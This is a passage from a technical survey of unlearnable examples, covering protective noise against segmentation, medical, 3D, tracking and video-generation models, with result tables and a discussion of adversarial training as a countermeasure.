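| CUDA | 10.7 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 51.6 | 29.9 |
| LSP | 18.6 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 30.1 | 20.5 |
| UnSeg | 11.7 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 2.3 |

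UnSeg's advantage is largest on Cityscapes. CUDA does slightly better than UnSeg on ADE20K by PQ and comes close on COCO, though it filters the images and does not limit changes to 8/255 per pixel. Cityscapes images are much larger, so CUDA's three-pixel-wide filter may change them too little.

UnSeg also worked when Mask2Former used a small Swin transformer as its encoder. Panoptic quality fell from 41.6% to 4.1% on ADE20K and from 63.9% to 7.2% on Cityscapes. Sun and colleagues suggest that the noise works well against transformers because the surrogate model is also a transformer. The ADE20K results fit that explanation, but on Cityscapes the transformer kept slightly more of its performance than the ResNet-50 did.

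The UnSeg experiments followed Mask2Former's standard recipe, which starts from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. UnSeg therefore seems to survive the kind of pretraining that defeated EM and several other methods in classification. It also lowered the scores of SAM-HQ, a refined version of SAM that keeps SAM's original weights frozen during training.

### Object detection

When Sun and colleagues trained the detector DINO on COCO images protected with the same segmentation noise, its AP fell from 48.7% to 6.1%. A detector also has to locate objects before it can classify them, so a shortcut to their location should reduce its accuracy.

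The protection was much weaker for small objects. AP fell from 62.9% to 2.4% on large objects, a relative loss of 96%, and from 31.1% to 9.3% on small ones, a relative loss of 70%. Mask2Former also kept more of its accuracy when outlining small objects, probably because they leave little room for the noise. UnSeg would therefore protect distant faces or number plates less than its overall score implies.

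The experiment tests one detector on one dataset and starts from noise designed for segmentation. It does not show whether a method designed for detectors would protect small objects better.

### The choice of surrogate

The surrogate has SAM's architecture but not its weights. Its image encoder starts from a masked autoencoder pretrained on ImageNet. Replacing this encoder with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels removed most of the protection. Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 then reached a panoptic quality (PQ) of 42.5% on Cityscapes, up from 5.7%. On ADE20K it reached 35.6%, close to the 39.7% achieved with clean training data.

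The weaker noise came from a surrogate with the same type of encoder as the trainer's model, so surrogate mismatch can't explain why it was weaker. Sun and colleagues think the masked autoencoder helps because it is not biased towards particular categories. Their test changed the architecture and the pretraining together, so it can't separate their effects.

SAM's pretrained weights matter less than UnSeg's design suggests. When Sun and colleagues started the generator from random weights, it protected all five Pascal VOC classes they tested better than the version built on SAM. For boats, mIoU was 6.5% with random weights and 19.1% with SAM's, where lower means stronger protection. SAM's main benefit may be that it lets the owner click on an object to protect it.

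### Protecting only some objects

UnSeg requires the user to indicate which objects to protect. In the main tests, this was done with masks from the datasets' own annotations, which an ordinary owner would not have. Sun and colleagues point out that SAM can generate masks, and rougher prompts such as points and boxes also worked. With all of Pascal VOC protected, mIoU was 6.0% with points, 6.4% with boxes and 6.2% with masks. The team still prefers masks because a click on a face could mean either the face or the whole person.

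Protection weakens when some objects remain clean. The following results are for DeepLabV1 when only five of the 20 object classes carried noise.

| Protected class | mIoU after clean training (%) | mIoU with five classes protected (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bird | 84.4 | 58.6 |
| Bottle | 74.7 | 40.4 |
| Bicycle | 35.6 | 16.4 |
| Aeroplane | 80.9 | 30.5 |
| Boat | 65.8 | 19.1 |

The model keeps more than two thirds of its clean score on birds and over half on bottles. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simple shapes and textures of those objects. The other fifteen classes may also contribute, since the model has to find them without the noise and could use what it learns from them to spot birds.

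### Countermeasures and clean images

Sun and colleagues tested four countermeasures with DeepLabV3, a later version of the same network. Without any countermeasure, it scored an mIoU of 5.8% on protected images. A slight blur raised this only to 7.3%, ordinary adversarial training to 23.1%, and a version of adversarial training designed for segmentation to 28.5%. JPEG compression worked best, at 44.8%, recovering more than half of the mIoU lost to the noise.

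The clean score of 75.1% comes from training without a countermeasure. Compression and adversarial training can both lower accuracy on clean data, so some of the remaining gap may not be due to the noise. This matters most for adversarial training, because this test used a strong setting, close to 8/255.

Adding clean images helps the trainer more than any of these. The next table shows the mIoU on Pascal VOC for a model trained on the clean images alone and for one also trained on the remaining, protected images.

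| Model and training data | 20% clean | 40% clean | 60% clean | 80% clean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepLabV3, clean images only | 71.5 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| DeepLabV3, with protected images | 72.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| DeepLabV1, clean images only | 69.0 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 70.5 |
| DeepLabV1, with protected images | 66.6 | 68.2 | 69.9 | 70.4 |

The protected images contribute almost nothing, and they slightly harm DeepLabV1 when clean images are scarce. But the test is not very demanding. DeepLabV3 reaches 76.2% when trained on the entire clean dataset, so the last 80% of the images would add less than five points even without noise. Owners can keep their pictures from being useful, but a trainer with a modest clean collection still gets a good model.

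UnSeg has had little outside testing. The Taskonomy experiments by Qu and colleagues support its result for segmentation, although the group trained the generator on several tasks instead of following the original recipe. No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat UnSeg's main tests or to break it with a countermeasure designed for it.

### Medical images

Medical segmentation usually involves finding one region, such as a tumour, in a scan. *Safeguarding Medical Image Segmentation Datasets against Unauthorized Training* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed UMed for this task, earlier in the same year as UnSeg. UMed uses two generators, one for the outline of the region and one for the texture inside it. Both learn to lower a surrogate's loss, as in EM, and leave the rest of the image unchanged. The budget is 4/255, with a lower limit where the texture is weak, because doctors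 may need fine detail.

The protector used U-Net, a common medical segmentation network, as the surrogate. The next table gives Dice scores on breast ultrasound images for U-Net and three related networks, including TransUNet, which contains a transformer. Dice is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas.

| Training data | U-Net (%) | Attention U-Net (%) | U-Net++ (%) | TransUNet (%) |
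|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 72.85 | 72.22 | 73.81 | 72.06 |
| EM | 32.55 | 31.00 | 70.52 | 69.70 |
| TAP | 34.77 | 19.73 | 70.06 | 67.41 |
| LSP | 34.16 | 18.67 | 73.37 | 70.82 |
| AR | 40.39 | 46.91 | 73.75 | 71.81 |
| UMed | 0.92 | 1.35 | 7.84 | 15.26 |

Switching to U-Net++ or TransUNet brings the score almost back to what training on clean data gives, for every method except UMed. A mismatch between the surrogate and the trained network doesn't fully explain this, because LSP and AR use no surrogate and fail in the same way. Lin and colleagues adapted LSP and AR to segmentation by treating the pixels inside and outside the tumour as two classes, and the larger networks apparently did not rely on the resulting patterns.

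UMed did worse on chest X-rays, where the task is to outline the lungs. TransUNet still scored 60.81% when trained on protected images, compared with 96.11% on clean data. Lungs are in nearly the same place in every X-ray, so a network can learn much of their outline from position alone, and noise that changes only pixel values does not remove that information.

UnSeg did better on a similar set of lung images, reducing U-Net++'s score to 0% with five different encoders, also at 4/255. The two papers used different training setups, so the comparison is indirect. On Kvasir-SEG, a set of polyp images, the methods look about equal. U-Net++'s mIoU was between 2.1% and 7.4% with UnSeg, and the corresponding score with UMed was 2.76%.

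Countermeasures largely defeat UMed at its normal budget. On the ultrasound images, U-Net's Dice score rose from 0.92% to 48.81% with a blur, 56.43% with JPEG compression and 71.91% with adversarial training. Raising the budget to 8/255 made the protection more resistant to blur and compression but not to adversarial training. At 12/255, adversarial training failed too, leaving the score at 0.38%, but noise that strong is harder to justify in a medical image.

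*Medical Unlearnable Examples* (Sun et al., 2024), by a different team from UnSeg's, also restricts the noise to selected pixels of a medical image. It selects the significant regions, which narrows the search for effective noise.

### Three-dimensional scans

CT and MRI scans consist of many parallel slices, and organs change gradually from one slice to the next. Networks for these scans use three-dimensional filters that combine neighbouring slices. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *VoxShield* that older noise fails on such data because the filters smooth it away.

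VoxShield trains a generator whose noise differs sharply between neighbouring slices. If $S_z$ is the strength of each spatial frequency in the noise on slice $z$, and there are $D$ slices, the generator minimises

$$L_{\text{ISC}}=-\frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{z=1}^{D-1}\|S_{z+1}-S_z\|_2$$

together with the surrogate's segmentation loss on the protected scan. A third term rewards noise that changes the surrogate's output as much as possible compared with the clean scan.

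On MRI scans of brain tumours, a 3D U-Net reached a Dice score of 80.0% after clean training, 69.3% with EM protection and 80.5% with LSP. UMed, adapted to three dimensions, reduced the score to 40.2%, and VoxShield reduced it to almost zero. On abdominal CT scans, the clean score was 88.6%, which UMed reduced to 26.3% and VoxShield to 6.8%. VoxShield also kept three other networks at or below 10.8% on the CT scans, while TransUNet reached 74.2% with EM.

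The term for the difference between slices only partly explains why VoxShield works. The score on CT scans was 32.9% without that term and 24.8% without the term for the surrogate's output. UMed's result lies between the two, so VoxShield needs both terms to beat it clearly.

Liu and colleagues did not test any countermeasures or compare VoxShield with UnSeg. Averaging neighbouring slices would be an obvious countermeasure, since it should weaken noise that changes abruptly between them while leaving most of the anatomy intact.

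### Point clouds

A point cloud represents an object or scene as a set of points in space, often measured by a laser scanner. It has no pixels, so methods such as LSP and CUDA cannot be applied directly. *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds* (2024) moves individual points with a method related to TAP. *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead transforms whole objects, giving each class its own rotation and scale. The rotation can reach 120 degrees around one axis, and the object shrinks to between 60% and 80% of its size. These changes preserve the object's shape, but they are not faint in the way that protective noise usually is.

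On ModelNet40, a set of objects in 40 classes, the average accuracy of twelve networks fell from 85.89% to 14.09%. The owner can also send authorised users the settings for each class so they can reverse the transformation. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of visual protection, includes this kind of authorised use in its definition of unlearnable examples.

The shortcut depends on what the trainer's network can detect. RIConv++, which is designed to ignore rotation, reached 75.86% when the protector used rotation alone. Adding scaling reduced this to 10.48%. On KITTI, a driving dataset, RIConv++ scored 99.80% even with both, about the same as after training on clean data.

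A trainer who knows the method can randomly rotate and rescale every object during training. This raised the average accuracy of ten networks on ModelNet40 to 56.19%, compared with 84.86% on clean data. Wang and colleagues suggest adding shears and twists, which existing networks are not designed to ignore.

They also tested segmentation on S3DIS, a set of indoor scans. PointNet++'s mIoU fell from 40.06% to 7.45%, and a point transformer's fell from 40.57% to 18.32%. SegNN, which builds its features with fixed filters instead of learning them, fell only from 50.27% to 46.30%. The trainer could therefore avoid most of the damage by choosing SegNN, which was also the best of the three networks on clean data.

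## Video and object tracking

An object tracker follows one target through a video. A person or a program draws a box around the target in the first frame, and the tracker predicts the target's box in every later frame. The target can be any kind of object, such as a car or a dog, so the tracker learns to find the part of a new frame that matches the target in an earlier one, rather than learning fixed classes.

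### How a tracker learns

SiamFC, a small and fairly old tracker, learns as follows:

1. Pick two frames at random from the same training video.
2. Crop the target and some of its surroundings from one frame (the template), and a search region from the other.
3. Run both crops through the same network to get their features.
4. Slide the template's features over those of the search region and score the match at each position.
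5. Adjust the network so that the score is high at the target's true position and low elsewhere.

If $z$ is the template, $x$ the search region, $f_\theta$ the network and $y$ the map of correct scores, SiamFC solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,x)}\,L\big(f_\theta(z)*f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

where $*$ is the sliding comparison in step 4.

A shortcut for a tracker has to connect two frames rather than predict a class, as it would for a classifier. The noise on the target in the template must match the noise on the target in the search region, even if the target has turned or doubled in size. The noise can be completely different in the next video, because SiamFC only matches frames from the same video.

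### Noise that follows the target

The large public datasets for training trackers consist mainly of videos that people uploaded to sites such as YouTube. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Unlearnable Examples*, made what they believe is the first attempt to stop trackers from learning from such videos. They began by adapting EM. Their version makes one square noise pattern for each video, 127 pixels on a side, and resizes it in every frame to fit the target's box:

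$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,x)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(\hat z)*f_\theta(\hat x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$$\hat z=\Phi(z,\phi(\delta,b_i),b_i),\qquad \hat x=\Phi(x,\phi(\delta,b_j),b_j)$$

Here $\delta$ is the video's pattern, and $b_i$ and $b_j$ are the target's boxes in the two frames. The function $\phi$ resizes the pattern to fit a box, and $\Phi$ adds the result to the image inside that box. The protector alternates between the two minimisations, as in ordinary EM.

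The main score is average overlap on GOT-10k, a large tracking dataset. Overlap is the intersection over union of the predicted and true boxes. A SiamFC tracker scored 35.5% when trained on clean videos and 27.0% when trained on EM videos. SiamFC also uses the target's surroundings to find it, so Wu and colleagues added a second pattern around the target, which lowered the score to 21.4%.

This version of EM needs a lot of time and storage. For GOT-10k, it took 33 hours and produced 3.4 gigabytes of patterns. The patterns are specific to the videos they were made for, so anyone protecting new videos has to run the method again.

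### A generator that knows the box

Temporal UE, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, replaces the stored patterns with a generator. The generator is a small transformer of a kind that usually draws images over many steps, but here it produces the noise in one pass. It takes the cropped target and the position and size of the target's box:

$$\hat z=z+G_w(z,\tilde b_i),\qquad \hat x=\Phi\big(x,\ G_w(c(x,b_j),\tilde b_j),\ b_j\big)$$

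$G_w$ is the generator with weights $w$, $c$ crops the target from the search region, and $\tilde b$ is a box in normalised coordinates. The generator can adapt the noise to each frame instead of stretching one fixed pattern. The noise budget is 8/255.

Training the generator takes 7 hours on one consumer graphics card, and it occupies 124 megabytes regardless of how many videos it protects. A quarter of the GOT-10k videos, about 2,300, was enough to train an effective generator. With this generator, SiamFC's overlap fell to 16.1%. Without the box as an input to the generator, the overlap was 22.5%, which is slightly worse protection than EM with noise on the surroundings.

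Wu and colleagues then added a temporal contrastive loss. Let $u$ and $u^+$ be the surrogate's features for two protected crops of the same target, and let $h_1,\dots,h_N$ be its features for the clean crops in the batch, which include clean copies of that target. The loss, as Wu and colleagues define it in their supplement, is

$$L_{\text{cl}}=-\log\frac{\exp(u\cdot u^+/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(u\cdot h_i/\tau)},\qquad \tau=0.05$$

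With only one clean crop, the loss reduces to $(u\cdot h_1-u\cdot u^+)/\tau$. If the two protected crops have a similarity of 0.9 and the clean crop is just as similar, the loss is 0. If the clean crop's similarity drops to 0.5, the loss falls to −8. The generator therefore lowers the loss by making the surrogate's features for protected crops similar to each other and different from those of any clean crop. A tracker that learns to match such crops should have trouble with clean video.

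In each round, the protector updates the generator to lower $L+0.05\,L_{\text{cl}}$, then updates the surrogate with the ordinary tracking loss $L$, because the trainer will use that loss. The contrastive loss reduced SiamFC's overlap from 16.1% to 12.1%. It mattered much more for transfer to OSTrack, a transformer tracker, which scored 41.6% with the generator alone and 18.0% with the contrastive loss added. On GOT-10k, the generator alone protected less well against OSTrack than plain EM (26.3%), so Temporal UE's whole advantage there comes from the contrastive loss.

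### Transfer from a small surrogate

SiamFC is far simpler than the trackers people use now. Wu and colleagues trained seven newer trackers on GOT-10k videos protected with SiamFC noise. The table shows their average overlap on clean GOT-10k test videos.

| Tracker | Clean (%) | TAP (%) | LSP (%) | AR (%) | EM (%) | Temporal UE (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SiamFC | 35.5 | 32.9 | 28.1 | 34.1 | 21.4 | 12.1 |
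| OSTrack | 71.0 | 17.0 | 27.8 | 67.0 | 26.3 | 18.0 |
| DropTrack | 75.9 | 51.7 | 27.8 | 66.9 | 21.6 | 17.1 |
| SeqTrack | 74.7 | 8.1 | 13.5 | 64.3 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| MixFormer | 70.7 | 12.4 | 20.9 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| STARK | 67.2 | 18.6 | 8.7 | 51.7 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| AQATrack | 73.2 | – | – | – | 19.4 | 16.2 |
| HIPTrack | 77.4 | – | – | – | 63.0 | 43.2 |

Temporal UE protects best against every tracker except OSTrack, where TAP is one point ahead. That lead means little, because Temporal UE does better against OSTrack on both other test sets. On OTB-100, an older benchmark, OSTrack's overall success score was 44.9% with TAP and 30.5% with Temporal UE.

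Tracking scores have no obvious equivalent of random guessing. A box that stayed at its starting position would still overlap a slow target for a while, so SeqTrack's 2.1% is probably lower than a stationary box would score. A tracker that scores 17% or 18% may also have learned very little about following objects.

AR barely works on any of these trackers. Resizing is a likely cause, because stretching the pattern to fit a box breaks AR's pixel-by-pixel rule. LSP's coarse patches survive stretching much better, which fits its stronger results. Weak noise is not the cause, since the published limit for AR and LSP allows a typical change of about 18 on the 0 to 255 scale, roughly four times AR's usual strength. Wu and colleagues had no class labels to use for either method, so they gave each video one of 100 patterns at random.

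Results on the surrogate poorly predict transfer. TAP noise made with SiamFC as the surrogate lowered SiamFC's score by less than three points but SeqTrack's by more than 66. A protector who tested TAP only on SiamFC would have discarded it. One possible reason for the difference is that the newer trackers, unlike SiamFC, learn to predict the size of the box directly, and noise that fills the box is a clue to its size.

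Experiments that varied the noise's position support this explanation. OSTrack's overlap was 18.0% when the noise covered only the target but 29.3% when it also covered the surroundings. Wu and colleagues suspect that noise outside the box makes the target's size ambiguous. For SiamFC, covering the surroundings as well strengthened the protection, lowering the OTB-100 score from 22.2% to 11.4%. The published comparisons use the placement that works better against each tracker, but someone protecting real videos would have to choose one in advance. Covering only the target seems safer, since 22.2% is still far below SiamFC's clean score of 58.6%.

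Stopping early would not help someone training SeqTrack on the protected videos unless they stopped very early. SeqTrack scored 9.7% after 100 of the usual 500 passes through the videos, and 2.1% after 200.

### Pretrained and frozen trackers

*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* and the tests of BAIT found that pretrained weights undo much of the protection for image classifiers. Most of the newer trackers normally start from pretrained weights too. In their standard recipes, OSTrack, SeqTrack and AQATrack start from transformers pretrained as masked autoencoders. DropTrack uses a masked autoencoder pretrained on video, while STARK and MixFormer use networks pretrained to classify ImageNet pictures. Wu and colleagues do not list the starting weights, but they followed each tracker's official settings, so the noise presumably worked despite pretraining in all these cases.

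The contrast with classifiers is sharp, since even plain EM left SeqTrack with only 8.1% overlap.

The tasks may explain the difference. Features that separate cats from trucks are most of what a classifier needs, but a tracker must tell one runner from another and place a box exactly around the right one. Pretraining helps less directly with that, and the part of the tracker that predicts the box usually starts from random weights.

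The noise also has an advantage in tracking because it covers only the target, so its presence separates the target from the background whatever the pattern looks like. UnSeg's noise also marks out an object, and it remained effective with pretrained encoders. STARK's performance collapsed as well, so masked autoencoders cannot be the whole explanation. Settling the matter would require training the same tracker from random and pretrained weights on the same protected videos.

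HIPTrack takes a trained DropTrack, freezes it and trains an additional network that summarises the target's past appearance. *HIPTrack* (2023) reports that DropTrack alone scores 75.9% on GOT-10k and the combination scores 77.4%, so nearly all of the performance comes from the frozen part. Wu and colleagues attribute HIPTrack's resistance to unlearnable examples to this freezing, because frozen weights cannot learn the shortcut.

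The explanation is convincing, but HIPTrack's score of 43.2% is also a large loss. The frozen DropTrack must have learned from clean videos, since a DropTrack trained on protected ones scores only 17.1%. Training the additional network on protected videos made the tracker over 30 points worse than the frozen part alone. The trainer gained nothing from the protected videos but could undo the loss by removing the additional network.

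Temporal UE had a similar effect on point tracking. DINO-Tracker follows individual points through a video, using the frozen image encoder DINOv2 and about 7.6 million trainable weights. Temporal UE lowered its position accuracy from 80.4% to 72.8%. Training used videos from the DAVIS collection with the noise added, and testing used videos from the same collection without it, so this was a less demanding test of generalisation than the others.

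### New videos and video segmentation

A generator is most useful if it works on videos outside its training set. Wu and colleagues applied the generator trained on GOT-10k to LaSOT, another tracking dataset, and trained STARK on the protected videos. Average overlap on GOT-10k fell from 55.6% to 4.1%. When they trained STARK on protected versions of both datasets, it scored 4.0%, compared with 66.2% for clean versions.

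The older methods did better here than one might expect. EM has no patterns for new videos, so Wu and colleagues applied patterns from GOT-10k videos to LaSOT videos. STARK's score still fell to 11.4%. Evidently the noise does not need to fit its particular target, as long as it stays on that target throughout the video.

Video object segmentation is a harder test. The model receives an outline of the target in the first frame and has to outline it in every later one. The standard score averages how well the predicted region overlaps the true one and how accurate its boundary is. Wu and colleagues drew a box around each outline, added noise inside the box, and trained two segmentation models on protected versions of DAVIS and YouTube-VOS.

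| Training data | STCN on DAVIS (%) | XMem on DAVIS (%) | XMem on YouTube-VOS (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 82.5 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| AR | 80.1 | 82.1 | 81.8 |
| LSP | 75.9 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| EM | 71.5 | 78.9 | 80.5 |
| Temporal UE | 63.6 | 64.2 | 61.3 |

Temporal UE again does best, but XMem keeps about three quarters of its clean score on DAVIS. A rectangle of noise shows roughly where the target is but not where its edges are, so the model still has to learn outlines from the picture. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that boxes lose this detail and suggest generating noise for the exact outline. Their method also adds the noise together where two targets overlap, which may spoil both patterns.

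### Finding the boxes automatically

The generator needs a box around the target in every frame, and few people would draw thousands of boxes before posting a video. Wu and colleagues tried EdgeBox, a simple program that proposes boxes around likely objects, and added noise to 15 proposals per frame.

STARK, trained on LaSOT videos protected this way, scored 18.9% on OTB-100. It scored 9.5% with exact boxes, 21.9% with EM and exact boxes, and 49.2% when trained on clean videos. STCN, trained on DAVIS, scored 55.5% with 15 automatic boxes and 50.1% with exact ones. Using 30 boxes weakened the protection, raising the score to 58.3%, probably because more of the noise landed on the background.

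Small errors in the boxes hardly weaken the protection. Randomly shifting the coordinates with a standard deviation of 32 raised STARK's score only from 9.5% to 10.5%. The score rose to 12.8% at 64 and 20.2% at 128. The noise still worked when its edges were well off the target's and when many other regions carried noise, so the box's edges can't fully explain the effect, and the tracker must also learn to match the noise between frames.

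### Untested defences and partial protection

Wu and colleagues report no tests of countermeasures in the paper or its supplement, and they leave detecting and removing the noise to future work. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) place Temporal UE in their lowest category for resistance to countermeasures.

The most serious omission is video compression. Video sites routinely re-encode uploads, so the noise has to survive compression before anyone trains on the video. Codecs store each frame as differences from nearby frames and discard fine detail, and both steps could damage noise that changes from frame to frame. A trainer could also try to weaken such noise by aligning crops of the target from neighbouring frames and averaging them.

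Wu and colleagues protected every training video in these experiments. A company building a tracker would also have unprotected public videos, and nobody has shown how much a few protected clips among them would affect the tracker.

No one appears to have published a test of these protections on action recognition either. A model for this task gives one label, such as "swimming", to a whole clip, so a pattern tied to the label would not have to follow an object from frame to frame. Wu and colleagues expect that the same noise on every frame may be enough, but they did not test this. Repeating the pattern would expose it to the same averaging attack as class-wise noise, especially in clips from a moving camera, where averaging would also blur the background.

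### Protecting people from video generators

Work since Temporal UE has mostly turned from trackers to models that generate video. Some of it protects against uses that involve no training. *VideoGuard* (2025) adds noise that makes the output of editing models inconsistent from frame to frame. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Robust Video Defense Framework against 3D-field Personalized Talking Face*, protect portrait videos from programs that build a talking likeness, and argue that making separate noise for every frame takes too much computation. *Protecting Your Video Content* spoils training data indirectly. Its noise makes captioning models write wrong or very short descriptions, which leaves poor captions for training video generators.

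The closest successor to unlearnable examples aims to stop people from fine-tuning a video generator on clips of someone's face. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* that protection designed for single images fails against these generators. Video generators first compress a clip into a much smaller set of numbers, combining neighbouring frames. Noise that turned a single reconstructed image almost black disrupted only the start of a video, and the picture gradually recovered in later frames.

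Noise optimised for a whole clip protected a 25-frame video well, but most of the protection disappeared when they kept only the last 9 frames, and the same noise failed on a different video. They instead use a short sequence of noise frames for each person, which repeats to fit any length of video. They optimise it over short windows from several clips and penalise noise that averaging would remove.

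Two members of that team also helped organise ECCV's *LifeGenIP* (2026), a September workshop whose challenge on unlearnable videos supplied some of the tests missing from the tracking work. The challenge had a noise budget of 16/255, twice the usual. *KVeil* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry. The first phase simulated misuse by giving one frame to a known generator, Wan2.2, and asking for a new video of the person. The winning entry used the same noise in every frame and scored 80.03 out of 100. Interpolating frames, averaging seven frames and compressing with the common H.264 codec left the score between 79 and 83. Repeating the noise evidently protects it from averaging over a few frames, though the tests did not include an attempt to recover the pattern from the whole clip.

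The second phase added fine-tuning and generators that the entrants could not use to design their noise. Higher scores mean stronger protection.

| Test | Generating from one frame | Fine-tuning on the clips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wan2.2, no countermeasure | 50.44 | 46.86 |
| Averaging frames, plus H.264 or reversal | 62.74 | 43.94 |
| H.264 alone | – | 34.19 |
| VideoPure, a purification method | 31.90 | – |
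| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 27.09 | 49.97 |
| Kling 3.0 | 29.57 | – |
| LTX-2 | – | 38.38 |

These scores combine how badly the generated video fails to show the person's face, how poor it looks and how far it departs from the prompt. Averaging frames can itself degrade the video, which may be why it raised one score. In the team's own test with Wan2.2, even an unprotected frame scored 16.79, 25.39 and 12.33 on the three parts, an average of about 18. The scores in the high twenties for HunyuanVideo and Kling are therefore probably not far above what those models would get without protection.

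Fine-tuning is the part of the challenge that matches the definition of an unlearnable example, and the noise transferred reasonably well to unseen models in that phase. Li and colleagues designed the noise differently for this phase because they expected fine-grained noise to fade during fine-tuning. On the face, they used the differences between the person and a computer-generated stranger, aligned to the person's facial features and moving with them from frame to frame. With the same prompt, face-protection scores after fine-tuning ranged from 75.81 to 98.28 depending on which of six candidate strangers they used. The winning noise was easier to see, with an invisibility score of 38.99, compared with about 50 for the second- and third-placed entries.

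## Adversarial training

A trainer can keep the same network, task and labels and change only the way the network learns. Adversarial training, which researchers developed to make models resist adversarial examples, trains the network on the hardest nearby version of each image. On protected images, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le\rho} L(f(x_i+\delta_i+a_i;\theta),y_i)$$

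Here $\delta_i$ is the protector's noise, $a_i$ is the trainer's change to the image, and the training budget $\rho$ caps that change for every pixel. The trainer finds $a_i$ by using PGD to raise the loss.

Suppose the protector's noise raises a pixel value from 100 to 108. With a training budget of 8/255, the trainer's search covers every value from 100 to 116, including the original. With a budget of 4/255, it covers 104 to 112, so it can weaken the noise but not remove it. A network that relied on a faint pattern would do badly on the altered images, so it has to learn features that changes of this size cannot erase, such as an object's overall shape.

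The search takes a lot of computation. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, used 10 PGD steps per image on CIFAR-10, so each update of the weights took about eleven times as many gradient calculations as in ordinary training. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean data, because it suppresses faint features that are genuinely useful. Their ResNet-18 lost more accuracy on the harder datasets:

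| Clean training data | Ordinary training (%) | Training budget 4/255 (%) | Training budget 8/255 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.66 | 89.51 | 84.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.27 | 64.50 | 58.27 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 80.66 | 66.62 | 53.12 |

### Early evidence and theory

When Huang and colleagues introduced EM in 2021, they noticed that it was weak against adversarial training. With the noise and adversarial training budgets both at 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tripling the noise budget to 24/255 lowered accuracy only to 79%.

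A month later, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that adversarial training limits the damage from any noise that stays within the training budget. If $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the expected loss on clean data and $R_{\text{adv}}$ the expected worst-case loss on protected data, then

$$R_{\text{clean}}(f)\le R_{\text{adv}}(f)\qquad\text{whenever}\quad \epsilon\le\rho$$

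When the training budget is at least as large as the noise budget, the altered images covered by the trainer's search include the clean image, so the highest loss among them is at least the clean image's loss. This holds for any network and any data.

The theorem does not guarantee a good model, because the trainer still has to achieve a low worst-case loss on new protected images as well as on the training set. It gives no bound when the training budget is too small and only a loose one when the budget is too large.

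Tao and colleagues also analyse a simple example with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the label, each weak feature averages 0.01 in the same direction, and all have a variance of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier is 92% accurate. A protector who can move each feature by 0.02 can reverse the direction of every weak one. The best classifier for the altered data gets only 50% on clean data, because the reversed features cancel the strong one. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 makes the classifier ignore the weak features, which restores accuracy to 84%. Accuracy stays eight points below the original because the weak features were useful before the protector changed them.

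The protector could instead exaggerate the weak features to 0.03, which, like EM, makes the data easier to fit. In this example, accuracy falls only to 90%, a much smaller drop than EM causes in real networks. The example assumes that training finds the best possible classifier, but a real network can stop learning once the shortcut has brought its loss close to zero.

Tao and colleagues tested six kinds of noise at 8/255, which left a ResNet-18 with 9.40% to 61.35% accuracy after ordinary training. Adversarial training at 8/255 raised this to between 82.84% and 86.74%, compared with 85.18% on clean data. Random changes of the same size helped little, so the benefit depends on searching for the worst-case change. The trainer doesn't need to match the protector's budget exactly. In a test that limited the overall size of the noise to 0.5, the best training budgets were between about 0.1 and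 0.4, depending on the noise.

### Robust error-minimising noise

Fu and colleagues designed robust error-minimising noise (REM) to withstand this kind of training. EM lowers the loss on the protected image, but the trainer's search can raise it again. REM lowers the loss that remains after the search:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\ \max_{\|a_i\|_\infty\le\rho'} L(f'(t(x_i+\delta_i)+a_i;\theta),y_i)$$

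The surrogate is $f'$, $t$ is a random crop or flip, and $\rho'$ is the training budget that the protector prepares for. On CIFAR-10, the procedure for each batch of images is as follows:

1. Add the current noise and make five randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image.
2. For each copy, use 10 PGD steps to find the change within $\rho'$ that raises the surrogate's loss most.
3. Average the gradients from the five copies and move the noise in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat steps 1 to 3 ten times.
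4. Train the surrogate for one step on a protected image with a new random crop and a new worst-case change.

The protector has to make $\epsilon$ larger than $\rho'$. Otherwise the search could set $a_i=-\delta_i$ and cancel the noise, so no noise could bring the worst-case loss below the loss on the clean image. Fu and colleagues recommend setting $\rho'$ to half of $\epsilon$.

The averaging over crops and flips is essential. Without it, a ResNet-18 trained with a budget of 4/255 reached 89.41% accuracy, almost the same as on clean data. With it, accuracy was 48.16%. Noise made without the averaging presumably fails when the trainer shifts the image by a few pixels, as LSP does without its coarse patches.

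REM took 22.6 hours to protect CIFAR-10 on one data-centre graphics card, compared with 0.4 hours for EM. Its nested searches required about 2.8 million gradient calculations on batches of images. Adversarial training in the same experiments required about 440,000, so protecting the data took roughly six times as much computation as training on it.

### A protection budget of 8/255 against a training budget of 4/255

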